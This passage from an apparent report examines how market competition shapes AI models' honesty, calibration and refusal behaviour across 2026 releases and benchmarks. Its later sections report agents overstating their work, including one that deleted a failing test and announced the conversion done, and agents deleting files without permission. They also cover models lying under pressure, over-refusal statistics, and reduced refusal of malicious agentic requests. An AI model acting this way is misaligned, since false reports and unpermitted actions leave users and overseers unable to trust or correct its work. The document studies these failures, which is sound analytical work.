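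| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, up from 32.4% | Up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1 | Flags results that don't reproduce |
| GPT-6 Sol | Within 1.1 points of Fable 5's best score on DeepSWE | Half the earlier promotional price | About half as many factual mistakes as its predecessor |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Nearly matches GPT-6 Astra | A fifth of Astra's token prices | A separate section on factuality |

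Price is prominent in several release announcements. The second sentence of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) is partly about cost, and the first section of OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* covers pricing. OpenAI advertises "near-Astra intelligence for a fifth of the price" in the main heading of *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*. In *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (November 2025), Anthropic was already presenting its pricing as a way to reach more users.

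Developers now often combine price and performance in a single claim about cost per task. Franzen (2026) observes in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* that they increasingly compete on useful work per dollar rather than on benchmark scores alone. OpenAI claimed that GPT-6 Sol beat Opus 5 on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, at 9% of the cost per task, according to *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026). Two months earlier, Anthropic had used the same benchmark to claim in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 passed about 1.5 times as many tasks as the next-best model for the same money. Reporting costs on shared tests makes it easier for customers to treat models as substitutes.

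Such comparisons depend on the settings a developer picks. Customers can choose how much effort a model puts into a task, and more effort usually improves the result but costs more. OpenAI compared Sol with Opus 5 at maximum effort on AutomationBench but at medium effort on OSWorld, a test of computer use, where Sol scored 60.5% and Opus 5 scored 60.3%. Using maximum effort makes Opus 5 look expensive, and using medium effort leaves out what it would have scored with more. OpenAI's comparisons were also out of date within hours, because Anthropic released Opus 5.5 the same day.

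Arena's rankings are less prominent than Meta's launch of Llama 4 might suggest. Anthropic didn't mention Arena when it launched Opus 5 in July 2026, although its models held Arena's top five places that month. None of the 14 benchmarks on Anthropic's product page for Claude Fable 5.2 is an Arena ranking either. Most test coding, science or office work, and people buying a model for that kind of work may not care about a general popularity vote. Anthropic could still use Arena privately to choose between candidate models.

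One benchmark on that page, a test of office work called AA-Briefcase, does compare models head to head. It gives each model a score against a list of criteria and an Elo rating based on the head-to-head comparisons. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 scored almost the same against the criteria, at 61.2% and 61.5%, but their Elo ratings were 1800 and 1669. On the usual Elo scale, Opus 5.5 would win about 68% of comparisons between the two. Something besides the listed criteria is probably helping Opus 5.5, which could be real quality that the criteria miss or could be presentation.

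### Clearer writing

Anthropic advertises clearer writing in Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.2, and OpenAI does the same for Sol and Luna. *Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 packs more brains for fewer bucks* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that Anthropic described communication as a concern for users of Opus 5. Sixty days after Opus 5 came out, Anthropic was selling its successor, Opus 5.5, which it says "leads with what matters, avoids jargon, and follows your writing rules" (Anthropic, *Claude Opus 5.5*).

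This is the clearest example in the announcements of a developer quickly improving something that customers could see and had complained about. It fits a pattern that Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) identified in the launch of Fable 5.1. The article suggested that launching a more intelligent model may no longer be enough, and that companies must also address customers' concerns.

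These customers seem to want a different style from the one Arena's voters reward. OpenAI promised fewer low-value details in Sol's answers, while Arena's voters favour longer and more heavily formatted ones. A developer that trained for customers who use its models for work might therefore train against some of the habits that win votes.

Clearer writing could help or hurt honesty. An engineer can check a plain explanation of a code change more easily than a dense one. But clear writing may also make a wrong explanation more convincing.

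### Honesty as a selling point

The launch of Opus 4.8 in May 2026 is good evidence that a developer can treat honesty as a selling point. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic was "leading with honesty as a headline trait". The company claimed that Opus 4.8 was about four times less likely than its predecessor to leave flaws in its own code unmentioned. Coding customers have reason to value this, because they lose time later to bugs the model doesn't mention.

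Anthropic used similar examples to promote Opus 5. In one, Opus 5 found the root cause of a bug in a popular package manager, while a competing model fixed only the symptom and reported the bug resolved. In another, a customer describes proposing a software design that Opus 5 objected to. When the customer insisted, the model still objected, but explained what was good about the idea and proposed a compromise.

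Anthropic chose these stories, so they can't establish how often Opus 5 behaves this way, but they show that the company expects some customers to like being contradicted. Participants in the flattery experiments preferred a model that took their side, but they were discussing personal quarrels, whereas an engineer who gets flattering advice about a design may have to rebuild it.

Visible quality still matters to the same customers. One customer quoted in the Opus 5 announcement tests models on building and revising slide decks and says that "artifact quality is what decides which model we ship". The customer mentions better formatting and fewer problems with slides, which a buyer can see at a glance.

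Honesty claims are also much harder to compare than capability claims. Anthropic bases its own largely on an automated behavioural audit that it designs and runs itself. The audit puts a model through roughly 2,000 simulated scenarios to check for failings such as deception. In the text of the Opus 5 announcement, Anthropic claims the lowest rates of deceptive behaviour without giving a number. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) reports that the model improves on or matches Sonnet 5 on "most measures", so it may have declined on others.

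OpenAI gives a figure for factual mistakes, but it comes from a test the company built itself. The test uses real conversations, with identifying details removed, in which users had flagged a mistake. Users can flag only the mistakes they notice, so the test probably underrepresents the errors that are hardest for a buyer to detect.

The choice of conversations may also favour new models. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong, but mostly different questions. On a test made up of questions the first model got wrong, the second will look far better, even though they are equally accurate. If many of the flagged mistakes came from Sol's predecessor, some of the reported improvement could come from how the conversations were chosen. OpenAI could rule this out by also testing both models on a random sample of conversations.

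The two companies also measure different things, since a model can make factual errors about the world without being deceptive, and vice versa.

Both companies publish capability scores on shared benchmarks alongside their rivals' scores, but on honesty they mostly compare each model with their own earlier ones. A customer can learn that Sol makes about half as many mistakes as GPT-5.6 Sol, but not whether it makes fewer than Opus 5.5. In February, Anthropic did claim that Opus 4.6 was at least as safe overall as any rival's leading model, but customers can't easily use that claim to compare models.

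The economic argument for voluntary disclosure assumes that a good seller can prove its quality cheaply. An improvement on a company's own private test proves little to someone choosing between companies, so reliance on these tests limits how far competition can reward honesty.

Calibration gets even less attention. Anthropic gave no calibration figure in the announcement of Opus 5 or on the product page for Fable 5.2. OpenAI's factuality claim doesn't show that its model is well calibrated, because a model could halve its mistakes and still state every remaining one with complete confidence.

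### Refusals in the system cards

Anthropic's announcement of Opus 5.5 describes it as the best model yet on the behavioural audit. The results on refusals in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the same model are more mixed:

| Test | Result for Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|
| Harmless requests | Rarely refused |
| Single harmful requests | Slightly fewer harmless answers than Opus 5, mainly on illegal substances |
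| Longer conversations | Better on biological weapons, worse on surveillance and influence operations |
| Benign and dual-use security tasks, as an agent | Helped more often than any other model tested |
| Malicious requests, as an agent | Refused less often than any other model tested |

Dual-use tasks could serve either defence or attack. The last two results together suggest that Opus 5.5 became more willing to help with everything. If it had instead become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, it would have helped more with the benign tasks and refused more of the malicious ones.

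Commercial pressure could produce this pattern, since needless refusals are the more visible error. Training a model to complete more tasks of every kind could also produce it, even if nobody was thinking about refusals. Anthropic ran the agent tests without the extra safeguards it applies to the released product, so the product would be harder to misuse than the model tested here.

The product page for Opus 5.5 doesn't mention the weaker results and refers readers to the system card for safety. Anthropic does mention refusals in its marketing when they become rarer. In the Opus 5 announcement, it said it expected its cybersecurity classifiers (separate programs that screen user requests) to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. It also published a separate announcement when it reduced false alarms in Fable 5's biology safeguards.

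The 85% reduction came largely from a change of policy. Anthropic allowed Opus 5 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, but still blocked it from writing programs to exploit them. Anthropic said it did this because Opus 5 was far worse than its strongest model, Mythos 5, at turning a vulnerability into an attack. In September it extended the same permission to Fable 5.1, which was much more capable at cybersecurity.

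Other decisions went against Anthropic's commercial interest. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the model's classifiers would "continue to block some benign or borderline uses". They raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch but still triggered more often than Opus 5's. Anthropic then gave Opus 5.5 a temporarily wider safety margin too, while it worked to reduce false alarms.

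Anthropic's safeguards lowered Opus 5.5's published score on AutomationBench. Zapier, which runs the benchmark, counted every safeguard intervention as a failure. In ordinary use, an older Claude model can take over a blocked task, so Anthropic says the score is lower than customers would get in practice. Anthropic kept the safeguards and published the score. A company that cared only about its benchmark results would have had a reason to loosen them, though fear of lawsuits or regulation could also explain the decision.

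Sending blocked requests to an older model also reduces the sales a lab loses to its safeguards. On Fable 5.2, Anthropic sends most flagged cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8 and biology questions to Opus 5, so the customer gets a weaker answer instead of none. Refusal quality depends partly on whether the customer can tell that this has happened, because otherwise they may think the weaker answer is the best Fable can produce.

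System cards also sometimes contain bad news about risk. In the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's warning about the limits of its tests of GPT-6 Astra also appeared in a system card. But both companies are large and closely watched, so cheaper competitors may disclose less.

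Safety can also be part of the sales pitch. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the company's "most robust safety stack to date" immediately after introducing the models and their relative prices. OpenAI says it spent several weeks looking for weaknesses and strengthening the system against attacks. These claims emphasise protection against misuse, which a cautious business may ask about before buying, but they aren't evidence of how honest the model is with an ordinary user.

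### What the companies say about training

Most claims in these announcements describe results rather than training aims. OpenAI says it trained Sol and Luna with methods similar to those it used for GPT-6 Astra, carrying over advances in professional work, factuality, coding, computer use and alignment. Factuality and alignment were therefore among the qualities it wanted in its cheaper models. This doesn't show how much weight OpenAI gave them relative to coding, or whether it changed that weight in response to competitors.

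Anthropic was more specific about Opus 5, saying it had "intentionally avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks". It had made the same choice for Opus 4.8. Anthropic was directly claiming that it gave up some improvement in a skill customers value because the skill is dangerous.

Anthropic avoided training Opus 5 in cybersecurity, but the model still improved substantially at it. Anthropic attributes this to the model's greater general ability. A company's aims are therefore hard to infer from its models' behaviour. A higher benchmark score doesn't prove that the developer targeted that benchmark, and a drop in honesty wouldn't prove that anyone had accepted the loss.

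Sonnet 5.5 costs the same per token as Sonnet 5, but Anthropic says that each task costs up to 30% less, so the saving must come from using fewer tokens. Opus 5.5's running cost fell by 40% and its basic token prices by 20%, so its token use fell by at most about a quarter (0.6/0.8 = 0.75). The true reduction is probably smaller, because the price of rereading stored text fell by 60%.

These savings confirm that Anthropic's newer models do the same work with fewer tokens. Shorter reasoning could mean fewer checks, but Sonnet 5.5 shows no sign of a general loss of ability, and its score on Terminal-Bench, a coding test, rose almost sevenfold. Anthropic doesn't say whether it rewarded brevity in training, and a model also uses fewer tokens when it gets a program right at the first attempt instead of having to fix it twice.

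## Benchmark scoring, calibration and honesty in released models

Launch announcements are full of benchmark scores, and most popular benchmarks give a model no credit for admitting that it doesn't know something. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is a large part of why models still hallucinate. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI, which competes on these benchmarks.

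### Why guessing pays

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 5% chance of being right, answering earns 0.05 points on average and abstaining earns none. Answering scores higher on average whenever the chance of being right is above zero, so a model that maximises its score never abstains.

Model A answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and abstains on the rest. Model B gives the same 60 correct answers but guesses on the other 40 and gets 10 right, as expected from blind guessing on questions with four options.

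| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Accuracy | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60% | 60 |
| B | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70% | 40 |

B scores higher on accuracy, although it knows no more than A and gave the user 30 false answers. Blind guessing raises scores far more on multiple-choice tests than on open questions. If the 40 questions had been about strangers' birthdays, guessing would have added only about 0.1 points on average.

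Kalai and colleagues checked how ten widely used benchmarks score "I don't know". Nine mark each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The nine include GPQA, the science test that Amazon's researchers used to tune their reasoning stage, and SWE-bench, which checks whether a software fix passes its tests. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score lower under its instructions than a fair answer that contains invented facts.

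The remedy is to take points away for errors. Let p be the chance that an answer is right, and let a wrong answer cost t/(1−t) points, where t is a threshold the examiner chooses. The expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p, the chance of being right, is greater than the threshold t. Abstaining scores zero, so the model should answer only in that case. With t = 0.75, the penalty for an error is 3 points (the paper gives it as 2, which doesn't match its own formula). Answering then gains 0.6 points on average when the model has a 90% chance of being right, and loses 0.6 when the chance is 60%. Model B's guesses were right a quarter of the time, so they would lower its score under any threshold above 0.25.

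Several exams have used penalties for wrong answers, including earlier versions of the SAT. Kalai and colleagues want each question to state its confidence threshold, because a model can't know how cautious to be if the penalty is secret. The same model could then answer a question when the threshold is 50% and decline it when the threshold is 90%. An auditor could check this without asking the model for a probability, by raising the threshold and seeing whether errors fall as they should.

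"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025) recommends changing how popular benchmarks are scored rather than adding another test for hallucination, since a lab that does well on one honesty test can still lose ground on all the other benchmarks. Even tests of factual accuracy can reward guessing. Three months after the paper, Google DeepMind (2025) announced the FACTS Benchmark Suite, whose headline score is average accuracy. Part of the suite consists of trivia-style questions that the model must answer without searching the web, so a lucky guess can raise the score.

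The scoring argument proves that there is an incentive to guess, but not that any developer has trained a model to do so. Scoring plausibly affects training, because developers use benchmarks to choose between versions and many checkable rewards work the same way. For example, Amazon's pass-or-fail reward for code gave a model no credit for admitting that its program was unfinished.

Competition can't be the whole explanation, because pre-training would produce false statements even at a lab with no rivals. A model can learn a famous person's birthday from many documents, but there is no pattern it can use to work out an obscure person's. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training documents appear exactly once, we should expect the base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every document is correct. Post-training could teach the model to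 say "I don't know" in these cases, so the incentives matter most in explaining why post-training still doesn't do this.

### Calibration before and after post-training

The classic evidence that post-training can harm calibration comes from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. Kalai and colleagues reprint its charts, which compare the probabilities GPT-4 gave to multiple-choice answers with how often those answers were right. The probabilities matched accuracy well before reinforcement learning and much less well afterwards.

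This makes sense given what each stage rewards. Pre-training penalises a model for giving a low probability to the text that comes next. A model that gives 90% to statements that are right only 70% of the time can reduce its penalty by becoming less confident.

Rewarding a model for right answers can make it overconfident. Suppose the evidence gives answer A a 70% chance of being right and answer B a 30% chance. A model that picks A 70% of the time and B the rest will be right in 58% of cases (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), but one that always picks A will be right in 70%. Training therefore pushes the model's probability of picking A towards 100%, though the evidence is no stronger. This could happen at any company that rewards accuracy, whatever its competitors do. The effect is on the model's internal probabilities, and a developer can separately train the model to describe its confidence accurately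 in words.

Princeton's more recent *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* covers 15 agents on two benchmarks, one of open-ended research tasks and one of customer service. It finds that calibration has improved noticeably in recent leading models. Discrimination, an agent's ability to tell the tasks it will solve from those it won't, has improved much less consistently and has sometimes got worse.

Calibration is easy to confuse with discrimination, which is how well an agent's confidence separates the tasks it solved from the ones it failed. An agent that succeeds at 80% of tasks and always says it is 80% confident is perfectly calibrated, but the user can't tell from its confidence which 20% of the work to check. Researchers measure discrimination with AUROC, the probability that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen task it solved than about a randomly chosen task it failed, so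 a score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

Grouping Princeton's agents by accuracy gives these averages, on scales where 1 is perfect:

| Accuracy | Agents | Calibration | Discrimination (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 70% | 5 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| 44% to 67% | 7 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Below 30% | 3 | 0.45 | 0.57 |

Calibration rises steeply with accuracy, but discrimination rises only slightly. The most accurate agent, which solved 80% of its tasks, had an AUROC of just 0.54.

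Princeton researchers interpret the improvement in calibration as evidence that deliberate optimisation works. That may be right, but much of the improvement could be a side effect of higher accuracy. If an agent always claims to be 85% confident and its success rate rises from 30% to 80%, the gap between its confidence and its success rate shrinks from 55 points to 5, even though the agent is no better at judging which tasks it will fail.

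If so, the part of calibration that improves automatically with capability has improved, while labs have mostly left alone the part that needs separate work. Neglect would produce this pattern, but discrimination may also have become harder, because a strong agent's remaining failures are probably subtler than a weak agent's. The tracker compares finished agents, so it can't show how post-training changed any of them. Repeating OpenAI's comparison for a current model would show that directly, but would require the developer's own versions from before and after post-training.

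### Accuracy and hallucination across releases

*AA-Omniscience*, a test built by the testing company Artificial Analysis, penalises errors. A right answer scores one point, a wrong answer loses one and an abstention scores zero, which is Kalai and colleagues' rule with a threshold of 50%. The company also reports a hallucination rate, which is wrong answers as a share of wrong answers and abstentions combined. By this measure, Model A scores 0% and Model B scores 100%.

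*AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, when the test launched. But the hallucination rate, which is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one, was 64% for Grok 4 and 81% for GPT-5. Out of 100 questions, Grok 4 would therefore get about 39 wrong and GPT-5 about 49. A buyer comparing only accuracy would have seen no difference between them. Only three leading models scored above zero, meaning they gave more right answers than wrong ones.

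Models with more knowledge didn't reliably guess less. Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's small models, had relatively little knowledge but a low hallucination rate, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had more knowledge and guessed more. *AA-Omniscience* suggests that models like Haiku may suit work with tools, since a model that detects a gap in its knowledge can look up the answer. Haiku is a counterexample to the worry that making models smaller and cheaper must make them overconfident.

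The launch results contain one hint of progress between releases. GPT-5.1, released three months after GPT-5, was among the models with high knowledge and relatively few hallucinations, while GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting was among those with high knowledge but too many wrong guesses. A difference in reasoning settings could explain some of the gap.

For a longer comparison across developers, the best evidence is an analysis that Arena published in July 2026. It took about 170,000 battles, extracted more than 2 million factual claims from the answers, and had AI agents check them by searching the web. In each battle, the model whose claims were more likely to be true on average won. These are the trends it found:

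| Developer | Factual accuracy across releases |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Improved steadily |
| xAI | Good in Grok 4, much worse in Grok 4.1, better again in later versions |
| Anthropic | About level over the past year; no Opus model beat November's Opus 4.5 until Opus 4.8 |
| Google | About level over the past year, with the older Gemini 2.5 models still its most accurate |
| Meta | Large improvement from Muse Spark to Muse Spark 1.1, but still behind other leading labs |

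Over the same period, voters' ratings rose for nearly every developer. Google's and Anthropic's models became more popular but not much more accurate. This is some of the most direct evidence that visible quality can improve while hidden quality stays the same.

The evidence for a trade-off between popularity and accuracy is weaker. Arena found a weak positive correlation between the two across models. xAI's Grok 4.3 does fit a trade-off, since it was more accurate than the 4.1 series but far less popular with voters, though a single model can be unpopular for many reasons.

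OpenAI's record fits poorly with the simplest version of the theory. It trained ChatGPT on users' clicks and was under intense pressure to increase daily use, yet it was the only developer whose models steadily improved in factual accuracy. It may have worked on this deliberately, since some of its researchers had published the case against guessing and it later advertised fewer factual mistakes in GPT-6 Sol. Arena found that voters generally prefer Anthropic's models, while OpenAI's newest are generally more accurate. Companies in the same market have evidently made different choices, or at least got different results.

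Arena's measure covers only claims that an agent can check on the web, and Arena doesn't name the models that do the checking in its description of the method. About 87% of the claims in ordinary conversations were true, and an answer contains five claims on average. If errors were spread at random, about half of all five-claim answers would contain at least one error (1 − 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). Errors probably cluster in difficult answers, which would make the share lower.

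### Knowing the truth and telling it

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, argue that many supposed tests of honesty measure accuracy instead. They first ask a model neutral questions to find out what it believes, then pressure it to say something else and check whether its answer contradicts that belief.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes the test as having more than 1,500 examples in six groups. Some prompt the model to continue a draft that contains falsehoods, and others test whether it will make up statistics or defend something false it said earlier. In another group, the model receives private instructions that state the facts but encourage it to tell the user something different.

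Larger models were more accurate on MASK but not more honest. Many of the leading models that did well on ordinary truthfulness tests readily lied when pressed. Because this comparison is across model sizes, it doesn't show whether honesty changed over time, but it counts against the hope that more capable models will automatically be more honest.

The examples with private instructions also show a problem that the economic theories left out. The business that buys access to a model often writes those instructions, while somebody else reads the answers. A shop might therefore prefer a model that is willing to lie to customers about a known fault in a product. Better information for buyers wouldn't solve this, because the buyer already knows about the lie and wants it. This is an inference from how companies sell models, and MASK doesn't measure how often businesses give such instructions.

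*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 kinds of behaviour, including honesty, manipulation and acceptance of human correction. A single general factor explained much of the variation, meaning that models that did well on some behaviours tended to do well on others. Developers therefore don't seem to be improving honesty at the expense of the other qualities tested. But the pattern could arise because some companies take more care over everything, and it would not reveal a trade-off between honesty and price or popularity.

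### Agents that overstate their work

A model's honesty about its own work matters more when it acts as an agent, because the user may see only its final summary. When Arena launched its agent ranking in June 2026, it described a behaviour it called "Bluffing", in which an agent leaves part of a job undone and presents the result as complete, although it could have mentioned the gap. Arena found bluffing rarer than openly leaving something out, but more consequential.

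The ranking itself did little to discourage it. Arena combined five measures:

- whether the user marked the task as a success;
- whether the user praised the work more than they complained;
- whether the user accepted the agent's corrections;
- how quickly the agent recovered from failed commands;
- whether it tried to use tools that don't exist.

A bluff the user didn't notice could improve the first two scores. The last two measured technical competence, and none of the five measured honesty.

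In October Arena added an Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 real sessions. IT之家 reports that it measures three failings: doing things the user didn't ask for, attributing facts or statements to the wrong source, and claiming to have finished an unfinished task. Arena found that scores were improving from one generation to the next, but that even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't.

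Several OpenAI models were near the top of the first ranking, and Arena singled out GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 as among the best. Opus 5.5 came sixth, ahead of Anthropic's more expensive flagship, Claude Fable, which came ninth. All three models that Arena singled out were released during the price war, which is evidence against the idea that it quickly made agents less honest. They might have scored higher without it, though, and a general index could hide a decline in one of the three behaviours.

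*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports a rate for overselling, a kind of dishonesty that includes calling unfinished work done, overstating certainty and hiding errors. The research group Transluce used a language model to check about 8,600 real coding sessions for overselling. Some sessions came from a public dataset called SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce staff's own use of coding agents. The model marked a case as severe if the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences.

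In one session, a user asked an agent to update a set of tests. The agent couldn't get one test to work, so it deleted the test, noted the deletion in its private reasoning, and then told the user "Integration Tests Converted" with a green tick.

The headline figure of about 2% applies only to the public sessions:

| Source | Sessions judged for overselling | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 4,788 | 1.8% |
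| Transluce's own | 3,627 | 0.1% |
| Both together | 8,415 | about 1.1% |

A company that ran 200 sessions a day would see three or four severe cases daily at the public rate, but only about one a week at Transluce's. The rates may differ because Transluce's staff use different models, set different tasks or supervise their agents more closely. Zhang warns that comparisons between models aren't reliable either, because each model worked on a different set of tasks.

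The true rate of overselling is probably higher than these figures, which leave out milder cases. Transluce also wrote the judging model's instructions mainly to avoid false reports of severe overselling. The judge could use only the transcript, so it may have missed agents that skipped a check and left no trace of it.

Experience with harder tasks is less encouraging. Ryan Greenblatt's Redwood Research essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which inspired Transluce's categories, describes sloppy work and overselling, mainly in Anthropic's models. Greenblatt often gives agents very hard tasks whose results are difficult to check, and he acknowledges that this makes the problem more common and more visible.

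Greenblatt's experience suggests that a low average rate of dishonesty may hide a much higher rate on the work where honesty matters most. Users soon discover a false claim when a program can test the result, but overselling is harder to catch and a more effective way to earn approval when nobody can easily check. Some people told him that OpenAI's Codex oversells less but is also less competent on vaguely specified tasks. If that is right, a customer choosing between the two products would have to weigh competence, which is easy to see, against honesty, which is not. However, this is second-hand opinion rather than measurement.

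### What happens when honesty has a ranking

Publishing honesty scores should help buyers detect hidden quality, which was the most important variable in the economic illustration. Whether it changes what developers train for depends partly on how prominent the scores are. Arena's ranking by factual accuracy began as a setting that visitors had to switch on, and it gave accuracy only 25% of the weight. In November, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) covered 69 models and more than a million sessions, with alignment on a separate page. Claude Fable 5.2 led the coding ranking by 107 points, and a customer who wanted a coding agent could easily have chosen one without opening the alignment page.

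Artificial Analysis has gone further towards what Kalai and colleagues recommended. By September 2026, its main Intelligence Index included AA-Omniscience as one of ten tests, according to its *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*. A developer that wants a high score on the index now has a reason to reduce guessing, though it can still make up for a bad AA-Omniscience result with good results on the other nine tests.

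Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that developers rarely publish scores on responsible-AI benchmarks for leading models. fargento's *The missing column* suggests that the scores may look bad and that no lab wants to publish first while its competitors publish nothing. If so, the economists' argument for voluntary disclosure fails at the first step, because even the best seller expects to look bad next to rivals who don't disclose. An outside tester avoids this problem by publishing everyone's results at once.

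There isn't yet good evidence that these rankings have changed any company's training. Opus 4.8 improved on Anthropic's previous best for factual accuracy, and Anthropic made honesty a main selling point at its launch. But the model came out in May, before Arena published its ranking. OpenAI's steady improvement also began earlier. Both companies had other reasons to work on accuracy, perhaps including customer complaints.

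A public ranking of honesty can become a target, as the ranking by votes did. Arena used 5 million votes, combined with written criteria, to train an image model that then reached second place on Arena's own leaderboard. A developer could build a similar reward from honesty scores. Whether this would be bad depends on how well the scores match real honesty.

Kalai and colleagues' rule is hard to game by changing behaviour alone. A model that always abstains scores zero, and one that always guesses loses points, so a model does best by answering exactly when its confidence is high enough. A model could still cheat by finding the answers. The Princeton researchers found that agents in their tests often went straight to websites that hosted copies of the benchmark's answers, and the researchers had to block those sites.

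Arena's measure of factual accuracy is easier to exploit because it averages over all the claims in an answer. Suppose an answer makes four claims and one is false, so 75% are true. Adding six obvious facts would raise this to 90% without correcting the error. Voters also tend to like longer answers, so the padding could improve both parts of the combined score. Making only safe claims would also raise measured accuracy, since Arena never penalises abstention in this part of the score, but voters would probably punish a model that did so too often.

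Honesty scores based on transcripts carry a different risk. Transluce's judge could catch the deleted test because the agent had mentioned deleting it in its reasoning. A developer that trained against such a judge might get an agent that reports its failures, or one that makes the same false claim and no longer writes down the evidence. The two would get similar scores, so a tester would have to check the work itself to tell them apart, for example by counting the tests before and after.

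Models used as judges can also be biased. Arena found that language models prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. If one company's model judged honesty, it might unfairly favor that company's models, and other companies could gain by imitating its style. Using several judges and comparing their scores with those of human reviewers would reduce the problem.

A reward-seeking model is much less likely to suspect it is being tested when an ordinary user asks for help with a spreadsheet than during a laboratory test. Both Arena and Transluce give this as a reason for studying real use. But users bring different tasks to different models, as they did in Transluce's data, which makes the models harder to compare. Arena assigns models to its agent sessions at random, so its comparisons should be fairer.

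One way to check whether honesty rankings work is to compare the behaviours they measure with similar ones they don't. Arena's index penalises an agent for claiming to have finished when it hasn't, but the failings IT之家 lists don't include poor discrimination, which means being bad at telling which tasks it will fail. If agents made fewer false claims of completion over the next year and their discrimination also improved, developers would probably be making their models more honest in general. If only the false claims became rarer, developers would more likely be training for the ranking.

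## Refusals in released models, including the cheapest

A model can err by helping someone do harm or by refusing someone who meant no harm. A fall in the number of refusals could mean that the model is wrongly refusing fewer people or that it is helping more people do harm.

### The two errors

Suppose a tester sends a model 100 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones, then repeats the test on two possible successors:

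| Model | Harmful, refused | Harmful, answered | Harmless, refused | Harmless, answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 10 | 50 | 950 |
| Successor A | 90 | 10 | 10 | 990 |
| Successor B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 950 |

Both successors refuse 100 requests, down from 140, so the company could truthfully advertise 29% fewer refusals for either. But A now helps with 40 more harmless requests, and B with 40 more harmful ones.

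Youden's J combines the two errors by subtracting the share of harmless requests a model refuses from the share of harmful requests it refuses. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores zero. The original model scores 0.85, A scores 0.89 and B scores 0.45.

appliedscientific's *RefusalBench* ranks models by this score. It also reports refusals of dual-use prompts, which could serve good or bad purposes. The figures for clearly dangerous prompts below come from adding the harmless rate back to the score:

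| Model | Harmless, refused | Dual-use, refused | Clearly dangerous, refused | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3% | 82% | 100% | 0.97 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 0% | 18% | 93% | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 17% | 96% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0% | 7% | 89% | 0.89 |
| GLM-5 | 0% | 9% | 73% | 0.73 |

Grok and Gemini respond almost identically to the clear cases but differently to most of the dual-use ones. RefusalBench counts refusing the dual-use prompts as the better behaviour, though a scientist with a legitimate question might disagree. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 32% of the harmless prompts, so its score can't be higher than 0.68.

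Older tests have become too easy to show differences between recent models. AIMS's *XSTest*, for example, describes a set of 450 prompts that pairs harmless requests with unsafe lookalikes, and marks it as saturated. Artificial Analysis launched a newer test, the Safety Index, on 1 December 2026. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the index includes harmless requests because a model that refused everything would otherwise come top. The index gives more weight to refusing harmful requests, and covers only harms that almost everyone condemns. Artificial Analysis plans to cover sycophancy and deception in later versions.

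### Safe completions

For several years OpenAI trained its models either to comply with a request or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. That works for openly malicious requests, but it is often hard to tell from one message why someone is asking. In August 2025 OpenAI described a replacement called safe completions, which trains models based on whether the answer is safe rather than on the user's apparent intent.

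Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain how it works. Fine-tuning first teaches the model three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses this reward:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. An answer that severely violates OpenAI's policy gets a safety score of 0, so it receives no reward however useful it is. An answer can get a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked or by offering a good alternative.

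Suppose a model gets a request that it can't safely answer in full, and its responses are scored as follows (the numbers are invented). Complete instructions score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so the reward is 0. A bare "I can't help with that" scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, so the reward is 0.1. A general explanation with some safe alternatives might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. The old reward depended on whether the model had correctly refused, so making the refusal more useful didn't increase it.

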